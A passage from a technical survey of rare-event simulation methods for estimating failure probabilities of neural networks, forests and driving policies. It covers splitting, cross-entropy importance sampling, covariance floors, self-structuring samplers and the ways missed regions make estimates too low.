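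A neural network can supply a better direction, because backpropagation gives the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use this in the moves. Gradient-based moves need a smooth density, so they replace the hard levels with a gradual penalty. An input with score s(x) below zero gets weight exp(−β|s(x)|), and an input at or above zero gets weight 1. At β = 0 this is the original distribution, and as β goes to infinity it becomes the distribution of dangerous inputs. The algorithm raises β in stages from β₀ = 0 and multiplies the average weight ratios, just as splitting multiplies fractions:

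p = Π E_{β_k}[exp(−(β_{k+1} − β_k)V(X))], where V(x) = max(−s(x), 0).

Between stages, each sample moves by Langevin or Hamiltonian steps. A Langevin step moves the sample a small distance along the gradient and adds noise. A Hamiltonian step gives the sample a random momentum and follows its path over several gradient evaluations. An acceptance test corrects for the approximations in both methods.

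Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two runs of the predictor. On an MNIST network with noise of size 0.15, the algorithm of Webb and colleagues gave estimates that were far too low when the chains were short, and it needed at least 500 steps per level to approach the reference value. The Hamiltonian version needed ten steps per level, and its estimates varied much less. The reference value came from a long run of the Hamiltonian method, but every method approached it as the chains grew longer. The simpler Langevin moves did at least as well as Hamiltonian moves.

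The difference was larger on ImageNet. For a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters, Webb and colleagues' algorithm returned a probability of zero even with long chains and large populations, while the gradient-informed versions returned a positive one. A user who had run only Webb and colleagues' algorithm would have concluded that the network was safe for the image tested.

### A learned score

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the score instead of the moves. It trains an encoder to map correctly classified and misclassified images to separate regions of a space, then scores each input by its proximity to the misclassified group. On 100 MNIST images, the average failure probability was 4.03×10⁻³ with crude sampling and between 4.02×10⁻³ and 4.03×10⁻³ with SCARCE. Standard subset simulation overestimated it at 9.6×10⁻³, about 2.4 times the crude-sampling estimate.

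An event with probability 0.004 is not rare, though, and crude Monte Carlo needs only about 25,000 runs to estimate it within 10%. Wang and colleagues trace the baseline's error to badly placed thresholds in its inherited settings, so the comparison is weak evidence against splitting with an ordinary margin. Their score also requires labelled failures in advance, which a tester lacks when failures are very rare.

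They prove a bound that holds wherever the run stops. If the fraction at each level is not too high on average, the estimate exceeds 1/δ times the true product with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, that factor is 20. The bound limits overestimates, whereas slow mixing usually causes underestimates. Wang and colleagues also apply splitting to language models, as does *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

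### Disconnected regions

Even with good moves, the score can lead the population away from the region that matters. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, show this with two standard Gaussian inputs. In the notation used here, the score is the larger of two functions:

s₁ = 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 beyond it;

s₂ = x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

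A ReLU network can represent this score exactly. The event s ≥ 0 happens when x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5. Its probability is 3.19×10⁻⁵, and 99% of that comes from x₁ ≥ 4. But at the early levels, the score rises ten times faster with x₂ than with x₁. With 500 samples per level and ρ = 0.2, perfect sampling would leave on average about one of the 100 survivors of the third level on the side toward x₁ ≥ 4. If that sample is lost, short moves from the remaining samples cannot reach that side again.

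Kanjilal and Bect ran standard subset simulation 10,000 times. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 3.23×10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly right, but most runs gave estimates that were far too low. The typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of nearly 80. With 4,000 samples per level, the typical error was still a factor of five. An importance sampling mixture centred at the dominating points (4, 0) and (0, 5) would reach a 10% standard error in about 1,000 runs.

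Disconnected regions harm the estimate less if the score rises towards all of them in the same way. In a second example with four symmetric regions, splitting usually lost some of them but still estimated the total probability well, because any remaining region gave the right conditional probabilities. The two half-planes of the two-ReLU network behave similarly.

As a remedy, Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into cones around the origin and give each cone its own sequence of levels. With two well-placed cones and 500 samples, the typical error in the first example fell from a factor of nearly 80 to a factor of about 3, but with a badly placed pair the error did not improve. Without prior knowledge, the natural choice is one cone for each combination of signs of the inputs. That makes four cones in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and far too many to be practical for an image.

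### Plateaus in a forest's score

A forest's output is constant on each of its boxes, so many samples have exactly the same score. For example, the single tree from the previous section outputs 0 if x₁ ≤ 2, 1 if x₁ > 2 and x₂ ≤ 3, and 5 otherwise. With standard Gaussian inputs and γ = 4, p is 3.07×10⁻⁵. Only 2.3% of the first population scores above 0, so for ρ = 0.1 step 2 sets the level at 0. Every sample is at or above that level, so step 3 records a fraction of 1, no sample drops out, and the algorithm repeats the same level forever. The stopping rule of Webb and colleagues does not help, because the running estimate never falls. A program that multiplies by ρ at each level, without counting the samples that reach it, would push the estimate towards zero.

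One remedy is to keep only samples strictly above the level. In the example, that leaves the 2.3% with x₁ > 2, but the next fraction is then P(x₂ > 3) = 0.00135, whatever the value of ρ. With 1,000 samples, there is a 26% chance that none reaches the next level, which makes the estimate zero. Walter warns of the same problem at any jump whose conditional probability is comparable to one over the population size.

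Walter proves that the usual estimator is inconsistent when the score has jumps, and derives three unbiased estimators for the method that replaces the lowest samples. Two of them use rᵢ, the number of times the i-th distinct score value appears during the run. The estimate is the product of (1 − rᵢ/N) when replacements must score strictly higher, and the product of (N−1)/(N−1+rᵢ) when they may tie. The third breaks ties using an independent uniform random number attached to each sample, which restores the variance formula for continuous scores. Cérou and Guyader break ties in the same way, but the ties they address come from copying samples.

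Walter tested these estimators on a logic puzzle with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. The score is the number of conditions satisfied, and the probability of satisfying all of them is 6×10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 samples, the estimator that allows ties had a relative standard deviation of about 18%. Another method, which replaced the count with a continuous score designed for the purpose, had a relative standard deviation of 33%. This was almost three times its theoretical value, because conditional sampling was harder with that method. Smoothing a forest's score might therefore make the estimate less precise.

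Breaking ties corrects the arithmetic but doesn't guide the moves, so a sample on a plateau has to find a higher box by chance. The gradient of a forest's output is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so Langevin and Hamiltonian moves lose their advantage. A forest with hundreds of trees has many more output values and smaller jumps, which should ease the problem, but none of these experiments tested splitting on a forest.

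### Splitting and the optimisation route

The mixed-integer search is better suited to forests than splitting is, because it treats the boxes as exact constraints and needs no slope. But it requires the full model, a piecewise linear structure, and inputs from a Gaussian or similarly tractable distribution. Splitting needs only a score that varies, a way to run the predictor, and moves that preserve the input distribution. Gradient-informed moves also need derivatives, which a tester with access only to outputs does not have.

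The two methods also differ in when their results can be reused. One splitting run estimates the probability at every threshold up to γ, because the population passes through each of them, but a new noise level requires a new run. A list of dominating points can be used at every noise level and needs a new search only when the threshold changes.

Arief and colleagues describe a trade-off between versatility and guarantees. General-purpose methods such as splitting work without detailed knowledge of the model, but users can verify their efficiency only by experiment. Splitting is logarithmically efficient when conditional sampling is perfect, but no practical check can establish that a chain in hundreds of dimensions comes close to perfect sampling. The mixture's guarantee depends on a complete list of dominating points. A solver can certify that the list is complete for a small network, but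 it is not feasible to obtain such a list for the ResNet18 on which plain splitting returned zero.

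## Fitting the proposal distribution from earlier samples

An analyst who can only run the predictor can still use importance sampling by learning the proposal from earlier draws. The analyst then uses the last part of the simulation budget to draw independent samples with known weights from the fitted proposal. Unlike in splitting, the estimate does not depend on how well a Markov chain has mixed.

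### The cross-entropy method

The analyst chooses a family of densities q_θ, such as all Gaussians with covariance Σ, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance proposal f*. The cross-entropy method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(f* ‖ q_θ) = E_{f*}[log f*(X) − log q_θ(X)],

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Only the last term depends on θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising

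E[I(g(X) ≥ γ) log q_θ(X)],

where X follows its original distribution. This is a maximum-likelihood fit to the dangerous inputs. For a Gaussian family, the solution has the mean of the dangerous inputs and, if the covariance is free, their covariance too.

Early samples contain almost no dangerous inputs, so the method raises the threshold in rounds:

1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, which is the original distribution in the first round.
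2. Set the level at the value that a fraction ρ of the outputs reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Keep the inputs at or above the level, the elite samples, and weight each by f(x)/q_θ(x).
4. Refit θ to the weighted elite samples.
5. Stop after a refit at level γ, and draw a fresh sample from the final proposal to estimate p.

The levels resemble those used in splitting, but the estimate is not a product of conditional probabilities across levels. A poor fit at an intermediate level makes the final proposal less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

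Suppose the high-risk set is the half-space x₁ ≥ 4, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the proposal has a free mean and fixed covariance, and ρ = 0.1. With large samples, the levels are 1.28, 3.04 and 4, and the fitted means are 1.75, 3.32 and 4.23. The final relative variance is 4.5, the same as for a proposal centred at the dominating point, and the method does not require the predictor's weights.

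The same family fails on the two-ReLU network. Dangerous inputs lie equally on both sides, so their mean is the origin, and the best Gaussian in the family is the original distribution. The level stays near 1.64 in every round. Fitting the covariance as well helps. The variance of x₁ rises to 17.9, and a 10% standard error takes about 1,750 runs, compared with 450 for the mixture over both dominating points. A family of two-component mixtures could do as well as that mixture, but the analyst would have to know that two components were needed. Deo and Murthy (2021) point out in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers* that no search can do better than the best member of the chosen family, and that choosing the family is harder than searching it.

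### Why weights degenerate in high dimension

The likelihood ratio compares two densities over all d inputs, including those that have no effect on the event. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the proposal shifts the mean of one irrelevant input by δ. This multiplies the second moment of the estimator by e^(δ²). With δ = 0.1, the increase is a harmless 1%. With 500 such inputs, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If δ is 0.2 for each of the 500, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and a handful of draws carry almost all the weight.

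Fitting the mean to m equally weighted elite samples gives an error of about 1/√m in each coordinate, so the factor is roughly e^(d/m). The method therefore needs at least as many elite samples as inputs, and more if it also fits a covariance matrix, which has d(d+1)/2 free entries.

### Driving policies with 500 random inputs

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* when they applied the cross-entropy method to simulated motorway driving. The policy under test shares two kilometres of road with five other cars. The random input X contains every car's starting position, orientation and speed, and 404 weights of a neural network that imitates human drivers. The dangerous event is a very short minimum time to collision.

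Their main setting was ρ = 0.01 with 5,000 runs per round, which leaves 50 elite samples for about 500 inputs. By the formula above, an unrestricted fit of the means would multiply the second moment by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. They restricted the family by keeping the original covariance of the driver weights and letting no mean move by more than 0.01. This keeps the likelihood ratios stable but limits how far the proposal can move towards the event.

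The learned proposal produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as crude Monte Carlo. For a driving policy that uses laser readings, 100,000 draws at the strictest threshold gave an estimate of 19.8×10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 8.9×10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1×10⁻⁶ for the same number of crude draws. But training the proposal had taken another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If all 600,000 runs had been used for crude Monte Carlo, the standard error at this threshold would have been about 5×10⁻⁶, lower than with the learned proposal.

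The cross-entropy method did better on a camera-based policy, where training took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further draws, its standard error was 1.8×10⁻⁵, while crude sampling with the same total of 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 3.9×10⁻⁵. Across the two policies and eight thresholds, the cross-entropy estimate was below the crude one seven times. This is weak evidence that typical estimates are biased downward, because the thresholds share samples, but unstable weights would produce a bias in that direction.

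Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, moved away from a fixed family. Their method raises a gradual penalty on safe inputs, as Tit and colleagues later did for image classifiers, and moves the samples with the help of the simulator's gradients. Write h_k for the unnormalised density at stage k and Z_k for its integral. The method estimates each ratio from the samples on both sides of the step:

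Z_k/Z_{k−1} = E_{k−1}[√(h_k/h_{k−1})] / E_k[√(h_{k−1}/h_k)].

The error grows as the overlap between neighbouring distributions shrinks. Sinha and colleagues increase the overlap without adding stages by training a normalising flow at each stage, an invertible neural network that maps the samples to a nearly standard Gaussian distribution. The flow's density is easy to compute. They tested the method on a formally verified system under changed conditions, a rocket design, and two learned navigation policies, and reported that it outperformed competing techniques. The method requires gradients, which a tester with access only to outputs would have to approximate.

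*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) continued the work on autonomous vehicles, using deep importance sampling. Since then, more general work on learned proposals has turned to flow-based models and to safeguards on the importance weights.

### Learning from weaker agents

Both the cross-entropy method and splitting need an output that rises as the input gets closer to causing a failure, but some tests report only whether the system failed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running the final agent for as many episodes as its training took, about 300,000, would have produced only a few failures to fit a proposal to.

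One solution is to fit the proposal using data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. A neural network predicts the probability of failure h(x) from the starting condition x and the stage of training. The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail from similar starting conditions. Overstating every risk by the same factor doesn't change the proposal, because it depends only on the relative risks.

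In this problem the same x can lead to either outcome, because the simulation has further randomness that the tester cannot control. The second moment is then the integral of f(x)²h(x)/q(x), and the proposal that minimises it is

q(x) ∝ √h(x) · f(x).

When h is always 0 or 1, q is the zero-variance proposal. Sampling from q takes little compute. We draw x from f, accept it with probability √h(x), and run the agent only on accepted starts. Each failure gets a weight proportional to 1/√h(x).

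Finding one failure of the humanoid typically took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Estimating its failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The same estimate for a driving task took 750 instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, the gain was about 3,000-fold in search but only 34-fold in estimation, because estimation requires samples from every kind of failure, while a search requires just one failure. Uesato and colleagues warn that a limited sample will often underestimate the failure probability if the network assigns too low a risk to some starting conditions.

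### A floor under the covariance

Even in one dimension, a perfect cross-entropy fit can produce an estimator with infinite variance. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) show this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* for the event X ≥ 4, where X is standard Gaussian. When both mean and variance are free, the best fit has mean 4.23 and variance 0.047. This matches how tightly dangerous inputs cluster above 4, but the fitted density q falls off much faster than the original density f. The estimator's second moment, the integral of f²/q, diverges whenever the variance of q is below one half.

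With 10,000 draws from that proposal, a typical estimate would be nearly right despite the infinite variance. Few draws land beyond 5, but inputs that far out hold only about 1% of the event's probability.

Shrinking variance does more damage during the search for the event. The method of Lorek and colleagues begins with a coverage stage, which is the cross-entropy loop without the weights in step 3. For a single Gaussian and ρ = 0.2, each unweighted refit moves the mean up by 1.4 of the current standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 47% of its previous value. The mean therefore moves a total of 1.4 × (1 + 0.47 + 0.22 + …), or about 2.6, and never reaches 4.

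They therefore place a floor under the covariance. The proposal is a Gaussian mixture whose components all satisfy

Σ_k ≻ ½Σ,

meaning that in every direction the component's variance exceeds half the original variance. The proof keeps a single component, with mixture weight π_k, in the denominator of f²/q. Up to a constant, the integrand is then at most

exp(−(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) + ½(x−μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(x−μ_k))/π_k.

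Under the constraint, the negative quadratic term outweighs the positive one, so the integral is finite for a rare-event set of any shape. A constraint on every component is easy to check and enforce, although one sufficiently broad component would be enough to make the integral finite. The dominating-point mixture satisfies the constraint automatically because its components have covariance Σ.

The program enforces the floor by setting Σ_k = L_kL_kᵀ + βΣ with β = ½. During the coverage stage, it lowers β when the levels stop rising and restores it once the proposal reaches γ. A separate fitting stage then draws from the coverage proposal, weights the draws properly and refits the mixture. It minimises either the forward divergence KL(f* ‖ q), as the cross-entropy method does, or the reverse divergence KL(q ‖ f*), with a smooth function in place of the indicator. An optional normalising flow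 can refine the result, but the finite-variance theorem does not cover the flow.

The table gives the standard error of an estimate from 100,000 draws, as a percentage of p. The crude Monte Carlo column is calculated from the formula for that method's relative error.

| Problem | Inputs | p | Crude | Coverage only | Reverse refit | Forward refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|X\| > 4 | 1 | 6.33×10⁻⁵ | 40% | 0.74% | 0.75% | 0.54% |
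| Two small discs | 2 | 4.79×10⁻⁶ | 144% | 0.99% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| Sum of lognormals | 10 | 4.68×10⁻⁴ | 15% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.68% |
| Powell function | 40 | 3.15×10⁻⁵ | 56% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 18% |
| Linearised ResNet | 62 | 6.0×10⁻⁵ | 41% | 2.4% | 0.68% | 2.1% |
| Linear function | 100 | 2.33×10⁻⁴ | 21% | 5.8% | 0.61% | 19% |

The top row shows the two-ReLU example without its irrelevant input. The forward refit has a relative variance of about 2.9, so it needs about 290 runs to reach a 10% standard error, while the dominating-point mixture needs 450. The 290 runs don't include training, which uses a batch of 25,000 runs for every level.

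In the 100-input problem, a single Gaussian centred at the dominating point would have a standard error of 0.63%, so the reverse refit is about as good as the analytical solution. The forward refit is hardly better than crude sampling. A mixture of 16 components in 100 dimensions has about 80,000 free covariance entries, far too many to estimate from the few thousand elite samples in a batch.

The ResNet row provides little information about neural networks. The random inputs are multipliers on 62 groups of the network's weights, and the event is a large rise in its loss on 24 fixed images. To save time, Lorek and colleagues replaced that loss with its first-order approximation, so the function they sampled is linear, its rare-event set is one half-space, and a single shifted Gaussian would solve the problem.

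They caution that an estimator with finite variance can still be unstable at a fixed budget, and their results include an example. On the 100-input linear function, the full cross-entropy method with the covariance floor met the theorem's conditions. Its 20 estimates, each from 100,000 draws, ranged from 2.0×10⁻⁹ to 7.8×10⁻⁴, while the true value was 2.3×10⁻⁴. All 20 used the same trained proposal, so this range excludes variation between training runs.

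The floor can also reduce efficiency. On the Powell function, an unconstrained cross-entropy fit had a standard error of 0.86%, compared with 3.3% for the same method with the floor. However, the observed error of an unconstrained fit is less trustworthy, and on the 62- and 100-input problems it returned an estimate of zero. Safe-ICE, another cross-entropy variant with a safeguard, returned 9×10⁻²⁴ on the Powell function.

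An older safeguard is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal. If the original distribution's share of the mixture is λ, no weight can exceed 1/λ. On the two discs, a share of 10% gave a standard error of 7.5%, compared with 1.8% for a similar fit that used the covariance floor instead.

### Stretching ordinary samples

The self-structuring sampler of Deo and Murthy avoids fitting a family at all. It draws X from the original distribution and moves it outwards. Choose a lower level l, well below γ, and suppose that g grows like the q-th power of the distance from the origin. Each coordinate then changes by

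Tᵢ(x) = xᵢ · (γ/l)^κᵢ(x), where κᵢ(x) = log(1 + |xᵢ|) / (q · maxⱼ log(1 + |xⱼ|)).

When q = 1, the largest coordinate grows by the full factor γ/l and smaller ones grow by smaller factors. The program runs the predictor at T(X) and weights each hit by f(T(X))J(X)/f(X), where J is the Jacobian determinant of T, the factor by which T expands volume near X.

The method relies on self-similarity. In the two-ReLU network, inputs with |x₁| ≥ 2 cluster just beyond 2 and −2, and those with |x₁| ≥ 4 cluster just beyond 4 and −4. Doubling x₁ roughly maps the first pattern onto the second, so ordinary samples indicate both regions. The unequal exponents preserve the pattern for other distributions. With heavy-tailed inputs, for example, a large total often comes from one extreme coordinate, and the transformation keeps the sample's small coordinates relatively small.

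The sampler never uses the predictor's output at intermediate levels, so it cannot fail the way subset simulation did in Kanjilal and Bect's example, where the score initially steered samples in the wrong direction.

Deo and Murthy prove logarithmic efficiency under two conditions on g. For large γ, every dangerous input must have only non-negative coordinates. And there must be a q > 0 and a limit g*, positive somewhere, such that

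g(n·xₙ)/n^q → g*(x) whenever xₙ → x,

for points with non-negative coordinates. The inputs may be normal, exponential or Weibull, among others, and may depend on each other. Each needs a tail for which −log P(Xᵢ > x) grows roughly like a power of x. An extension covers lognormal and Pareto inputs. The level l may be any function of γ that grows more slowly than every power of γ.

A ReLU network has the required limit with q = 1. The limit is the same network without the constants in its layers, which become negligible far from the origin. This limit must be positive somewhere, which excludes a clipped network such as max(x₁, 0) − max(x₁ − 1, 0). The sign condition is more restrictive. With two Gaussian inputs, even g(x) = x₁ violates it, because x₂ can be negative when x₁ is large. Deo and Murthy's examples assume inputs with a lower bound. The theorem as stated does not cover Gaussian inputs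 to a typical network, though one could probably treat each combination of signs separately, since T preserves signs.

A random forest also fails. Its output is bounded, so g(n·xₙ)/n^q tends to zero for every positive q, and g* is never positive.

The estimator remains unbiased when these conditions fail, and for Gaussian inputs a simpler argument shows that stretching is still logarithmically efficient. Multiply every coordinate of a standard Gaussian by the same factor c. The weight at x is

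c^d · exp(−½‖x‖²(1 − 1/c²)).

If the nearest dangerous input is at distance D and c = D, every hit has a weight of at most √e · D^d · exp(−½D²). This is the bound from the efficiency theorem for dominating points, with √e · D^d in place of r. The rest of that theorem's proof also applies to networks, and the argument for shrinking noise also applies to forests.

Because of the factor D^d, the criterion can guarantee little in practice. For the two-ReLU network at γ = 4 and c = 4, uniform stretching needs about 5,200 runs to reach a 10% standard error. Each further irrelevant input multiplies the second moment by 2.87. With eight inputs, the method needs three million runs, almost twice as many as crude Monte Carlo. The unequal exponents should slow this growth, but Deo and Murthy's main experiments stretch only five inputs.

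One of those experiments estimates the probability of a very long journey on a five-by-five grid whose travel costs depend on five heavy-tailed factors. When that probability was near 10⁻⁶, the sampler cut the variance by more than 99.99% for any l between 200 and 450. Choosing l meant comparing sample variances, which takes some trial runs.

The credit-risk experiment estimates the probability that about 20% or more of 3,000 loans default. A ReLU network takes five economic factors as input, and its output raises or lowers every loan's chance of default. The sampler stretches the factors, then tilts each loan's default probability until the expected loss equals the threshold, applying a weight for each step. For event probabilities from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹, the logarithm of the variance was 1.6 to 2 times that of crude sampling, where 2 is ideal. At 10⁻⁹, a ratio of 1.6 would still mean a relative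 variance of about 4,000, compared with a billion for crude Monte Carlo.

The network in this test has one hidden layer in which every weight is 1/5 and every bias is zero. Because the factors are never negative, every ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and the network computes a multiple of the factors' sum. The theorem also applies to networks whose output is not linear in the factors, but this experiment does not test one.

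## Missed regions and estimates that look precise but are too low

An estimator can be unbiased and still produce an estimate that is too low in nearly every run. This happens when the proposal almost never samples a part of the rare-event set that holds much of the set's probability. A draw that lands there gets an enormous weight, which keeps the long-run average correct, but nearly all runs contain no such draw.

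In the two-ReLU network with γ = 4, the dangerous half-planes x₁ ≥ 4 and x₁ ≤ −4 each have probability 3.17×10⁻⁵. If the tester has found only the point (4, 0) and centres a single Gaussian proposal there, the weight is L(x) = e^(8−4x₁). About half of the draws land in the right half-plane, but the probability that a draw lands in the left one is P(N(0,1) ≥ 8), or 6.2×10⁻¹⁶.

With 10,000 draws, the estimate is typically near 3.17×10⁻⁵, half the true value of 6.33×10⁻⁵. Its standard error is about 2%, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 3.04×10⁻⁵ to 3.30×10⁻⁵, and the true value is 47 standard errors above the estimate. If a draw did reach the left half-plane, its weight would be at least e²⁴, or 26 billion, and the estimated probability would exceed two million.

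The second moment has one part for each half-plane:

Ẽ[Z²] = e¹⁶ P(N(0,1) ≥ 8) + e¹⁶ P(N(0,1) ≤ 0) ≈ 5.5×10⁻⁹ + 4.4×10⁶.

Dividing by p² gives a true relative variance of about 10¹⁵, compared with 15,800 for crude Monte Carlo. But the sample contains only the first part, so the relative variance computed from it is near 4.5, the same as for the correct mixture over both points.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. Changing the network to

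g(x) = max(x₁, 0) + (4/3)·max(−x₁, 0)

moves the edge of the left region to x₁ = −3 and raises the true probability to 1.38×10⁻³. The proposal centred at (4, 0) still gives 3.17×10⁻⁵ with a sample relative variance near 4.5, and the estimate is now 44 times too low. Crude Monte Carlo would do better here, since 10,000 ordinary runs produce about 14 hits.

### The under-estimation theorem

Arief and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both cases. Let X be a standard Gaussian random variable, let the event be X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ with 0 < k < 3, and suppose the samples come from N(γ, 1).

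The first part of the theorem is that Ẽ[Z²]/p² grows exponentially in γ. The left region contributes e^(γ²) P(N(0,1) ≥ (k−1)γ) to the second moment. For k above 1, this is roughly exp(γ² − ½(k−1)²γ²), while p² is roughly exp(−γ²). The ratio therefore grows exponentially if (k−1)² < 4, that is, if k < 3. Dieker and Mandjes's criterion for a single shift gives the same limit, because it requires every dangerous input to be at least 2γ from −γ.

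The second part describes what the tester sees. If the number of draws n grows only polynomially in γ, then for every ε > 0

P̃(|p̂ − P(X ≥ γ)| > ε·P(X ≥ γ)) = O(γ/(nε²)).

So with n well above γ, the estimate is close to the probability of the right region alone. The theorem also shows that, with high probability, the sample's ratio of mean square to squared mean stays below a limit that grows only in proportion to γ. The tester therefore sees a small relative variance even though the true one grows extremely fast.

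The error depends on k. For k = 3/4, the case with the edge at −3, the estimate is 44 times too low at γ = 4 and 1.6 million times too low at γ = 8. For k = 1, it is half the true value at every γ. For k between 1 and 3, the missed share of p goes to zero as γ grows, even though the relative variance still grows without bound.

Practical algorithms can fail in the same way. In a two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was under 5% at most thresholds. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40% too low, while a cross-entropy fit with two components did well. Their second test used the outside of a five-dimensional ball, where every point on the sphere is a dominating point. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 components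 all gave estimates that were too low, although the error shrank as the number of components grew.

### How large a sample would be enough

According to Choi and Glynn, a sample of limited size estimates the probability of only the part of the event that the draws can reach. As the sample grows, the error first shrinks in the usual way, then stays at the missed share until the sample is large enough to reach the rest of the event. For the two-ReLU network, this plateau lasts until around 10¹⁵ draws.

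An estimate can also be too low when the event is a single half-space, if the proposal is centred too far past the boundary. For the event X ≥ 4, 1,000 draws from the earlier proposal centred at 8 typically give an estimate of about 2×10⁻⁶, less than a tenth of the true 3.17×10⁻⁵.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the general rule that about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the zero-variance distribution. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives similar necessary sample sizes and constructs functions for which smaller samples give a large error with high probability.

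The short form of the rule can mislead when there are two regions. In the two-ReLU example, D is the average of log(L(X)/p) over dangerous inputs. This logarithm is about 0.8 on the right and 34.6 on the left, so D is 17.7 and the rule gives a sample size of e^D, or 47 million draws. But the chance that any of those draws lands in the left half-plane is about 3 in 100 million.

The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, allows for this. With e^(D+t) draws, it bounds the average relative error by

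e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log(L(X)/p) > D + t/2),

where X is a random dangerous input. The probability under the root is 1/2 until t exceeds 32, so the bound promises nothing at 47 million draws. The rule e^D is a good guide only when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average.

### The counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang

Glasserman and Wang published counterexamples to single-point proposals in 1997. In one, each of m independent terms is a Gaussian variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The event is that the average of the terms is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The average is far more likely to be at least 1.5 than at most −1.5, so a proposal based on large-deviations theory would tilt the distribution until the expected average is 1.5.

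The second moment of the resulting estimator grows about 2.4-fold with each added term and goes to infinity with m. For crude Monte Carlo, the second moment is p, which is at most 1. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* gives these as examples where a proposal consistent with large-deviations theory does much worse than direct simulation, and remedies this with mixtures of tilted distributions.

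*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, by Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, repeats the example and reaches a different conclusion. With 10,000 samples, the one-sided estimator performed almost exactly as well as one that covered both sides. The lower side accounts for 0.8% of p at m = 10 and a fraction of about 5×10⁻¹⁹ at m = 100, and none of ten million further draws from the one-sided proposal landed there. Draws on the lower side make the one-sided estimator's variance enormous, but testers won't see them and missing them hardly changes the estimate.

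### Probabilistic efficiency

Their alternative criterion looks at the error directly. For a tolerance ε, let δ_ε be the smallest δ for which

P̃(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ ε.

An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for some sample size n that grows subexponentially in −log p, δ_ε goes to zero for every ε as the event becomes rarer. It is weakly efficient if δ_ε merely stays below 1 in the limit. Even an estimator that always captured just 1% of p would be weakly efficient.

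To check the criterion, split the event into a part with probability p₁ that the proposal handles efficiently and a remainder with probability p₂. Write Z₁ for a draw's contribution from the first part and q₂ for the chance that a draw lands in the remainder. If nq₂ < ε, then

δ_ε ≤ √(Var(Z₁)/(n·p₁²·(ε − nq₂))) + p₂/p.

The first term is sampling error. The second is the missed share, which more draws do not reduce. For the two-ReLU network with the single proposal, 10,000 draws and ε = 0.05, the terms are 0.095 and 0.5.

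Therefore, when one dominating point is more likely than all the others, a proposal centred there is strongly efficient on its own. If several points tie for most likely, the mixture needs all of them and no others. The proof assumes that the number of dominating points is finite, the set is fixed, and the random input concentrates around its mean. A search that returns points in order of likelihood could then stop after its first round, or once it has found all the tied points.

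This can save a lot of time. One of the paper's experiments adds Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimates how often the noise changes the prediction of a network with two layers of 20 ReLU units. After a week, the mixed-integer search had found 100 dominating points and was still incomplete. Estimates from the nearest point alone were close to those from mixtures of up to 41 points, and both agreed with crude Monte Carlo where that was feasible. At a noise level of 0.2, where p is 1.17×10⁻⁵, the half-space beyond the nearest point contained 78% of the probability.

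That figure does not mean that the single proposal misses 22% of p. In the random-walk experiment, the half-space beyond the nearest point holds 74% to 85% of p, and the 0.4% to 1.4% of draws that land in dangerous regions outside it supply most of the rest. The part that causes the inefficiency lies inside the ball from Dieker and Mandjes's criterion and holds at most about 2×10⁻⁸ of p. Leaving a dominating point out of the mixture is therefore harmless if draws from a neighbouring component reach its region often enough.

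The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. Nominal 95% intervals based on only the nearest point contained the true value in 89% to 95% of runs for the random walk. For the digit, they contained it in about 88% of runs at three noise levels and 95% at the lowest noise level. With 100 points, the intervals for the digit contained it in 93% to 95% of runs. A more conservative interval from the same paper contained the true value in at least 97% of runs in every experiment.

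A two-sided version of the random walk has two equally likely nearest points. When the proposal included only one of them, the estimates were 47% to 52% of those from the full mixture. The paper describes this as weakly efficient and a good indication of the order of magnitude. That may be enough for a first screening, but the confidence intervals around these estimates exclude the true probability.

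### How much probability the missed regions hold

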